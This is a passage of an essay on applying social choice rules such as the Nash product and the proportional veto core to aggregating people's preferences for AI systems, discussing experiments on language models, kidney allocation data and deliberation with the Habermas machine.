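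Asking a language model what everyone would accept may be a poor substitute for an explicit rule. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when models were asked for a division of goods that was "acceptable by all", every model tended to choose the one with the highest total utility.

None of these experiments compares the Nash product, a rule for the worst-off, vetoes and a plain sum on the same human data. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) uses the Nash product to choose a lottery over statements. In theory, no group can then use its proportional influence to get a lottery that all its members prefer. This is a different kind of core from Moulin's because it protects a group's share of influence rather than its power to block.

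### From present preferences to extrapolated ones

The proportional veto core is never empty, and an AI can always meet a floor set at what each person would expect from a coin toss, whether or not people have reflected on their preferences. Reflection could raise or lower how often a majority overrides a minority and how much is lost by imposing a floor, because both depend on how people disagree.

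Present preferences may not be stable. The kidney data that Wojtowicz and colleagues used come partly from research into whether people's moral choices stay the same over time. Their study and the one by Dong and colleagues both relied on simple models of what people value, so some of the apparent disagreement may come from errors in the models. Some may also come from careless answers.

The options in these studies were also very limited, and nobody could ask an AI to punish heretics or rebuild one temple with the stones of another. The samples are also too small to find the very rare preferences that could make a universal veto fail. Even if none of the 2,387 people who compared responses had a particular extreme wish, up to one in 800 people in the wider population could have it, at 95% confidence.

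A more relevant experiment would apply the same rules before and after people learn more and discuss the question. Some evidence suggests that discussion can reduce disagreement. Chooi and colleagues report that groups using the Habermas machine, an AI system that drafts statements of a group's shared views, moved towards a common position. But a short discussion is a small step towards extrapolation, and people who agree more after it might still disagree about what a superintelligence should do.
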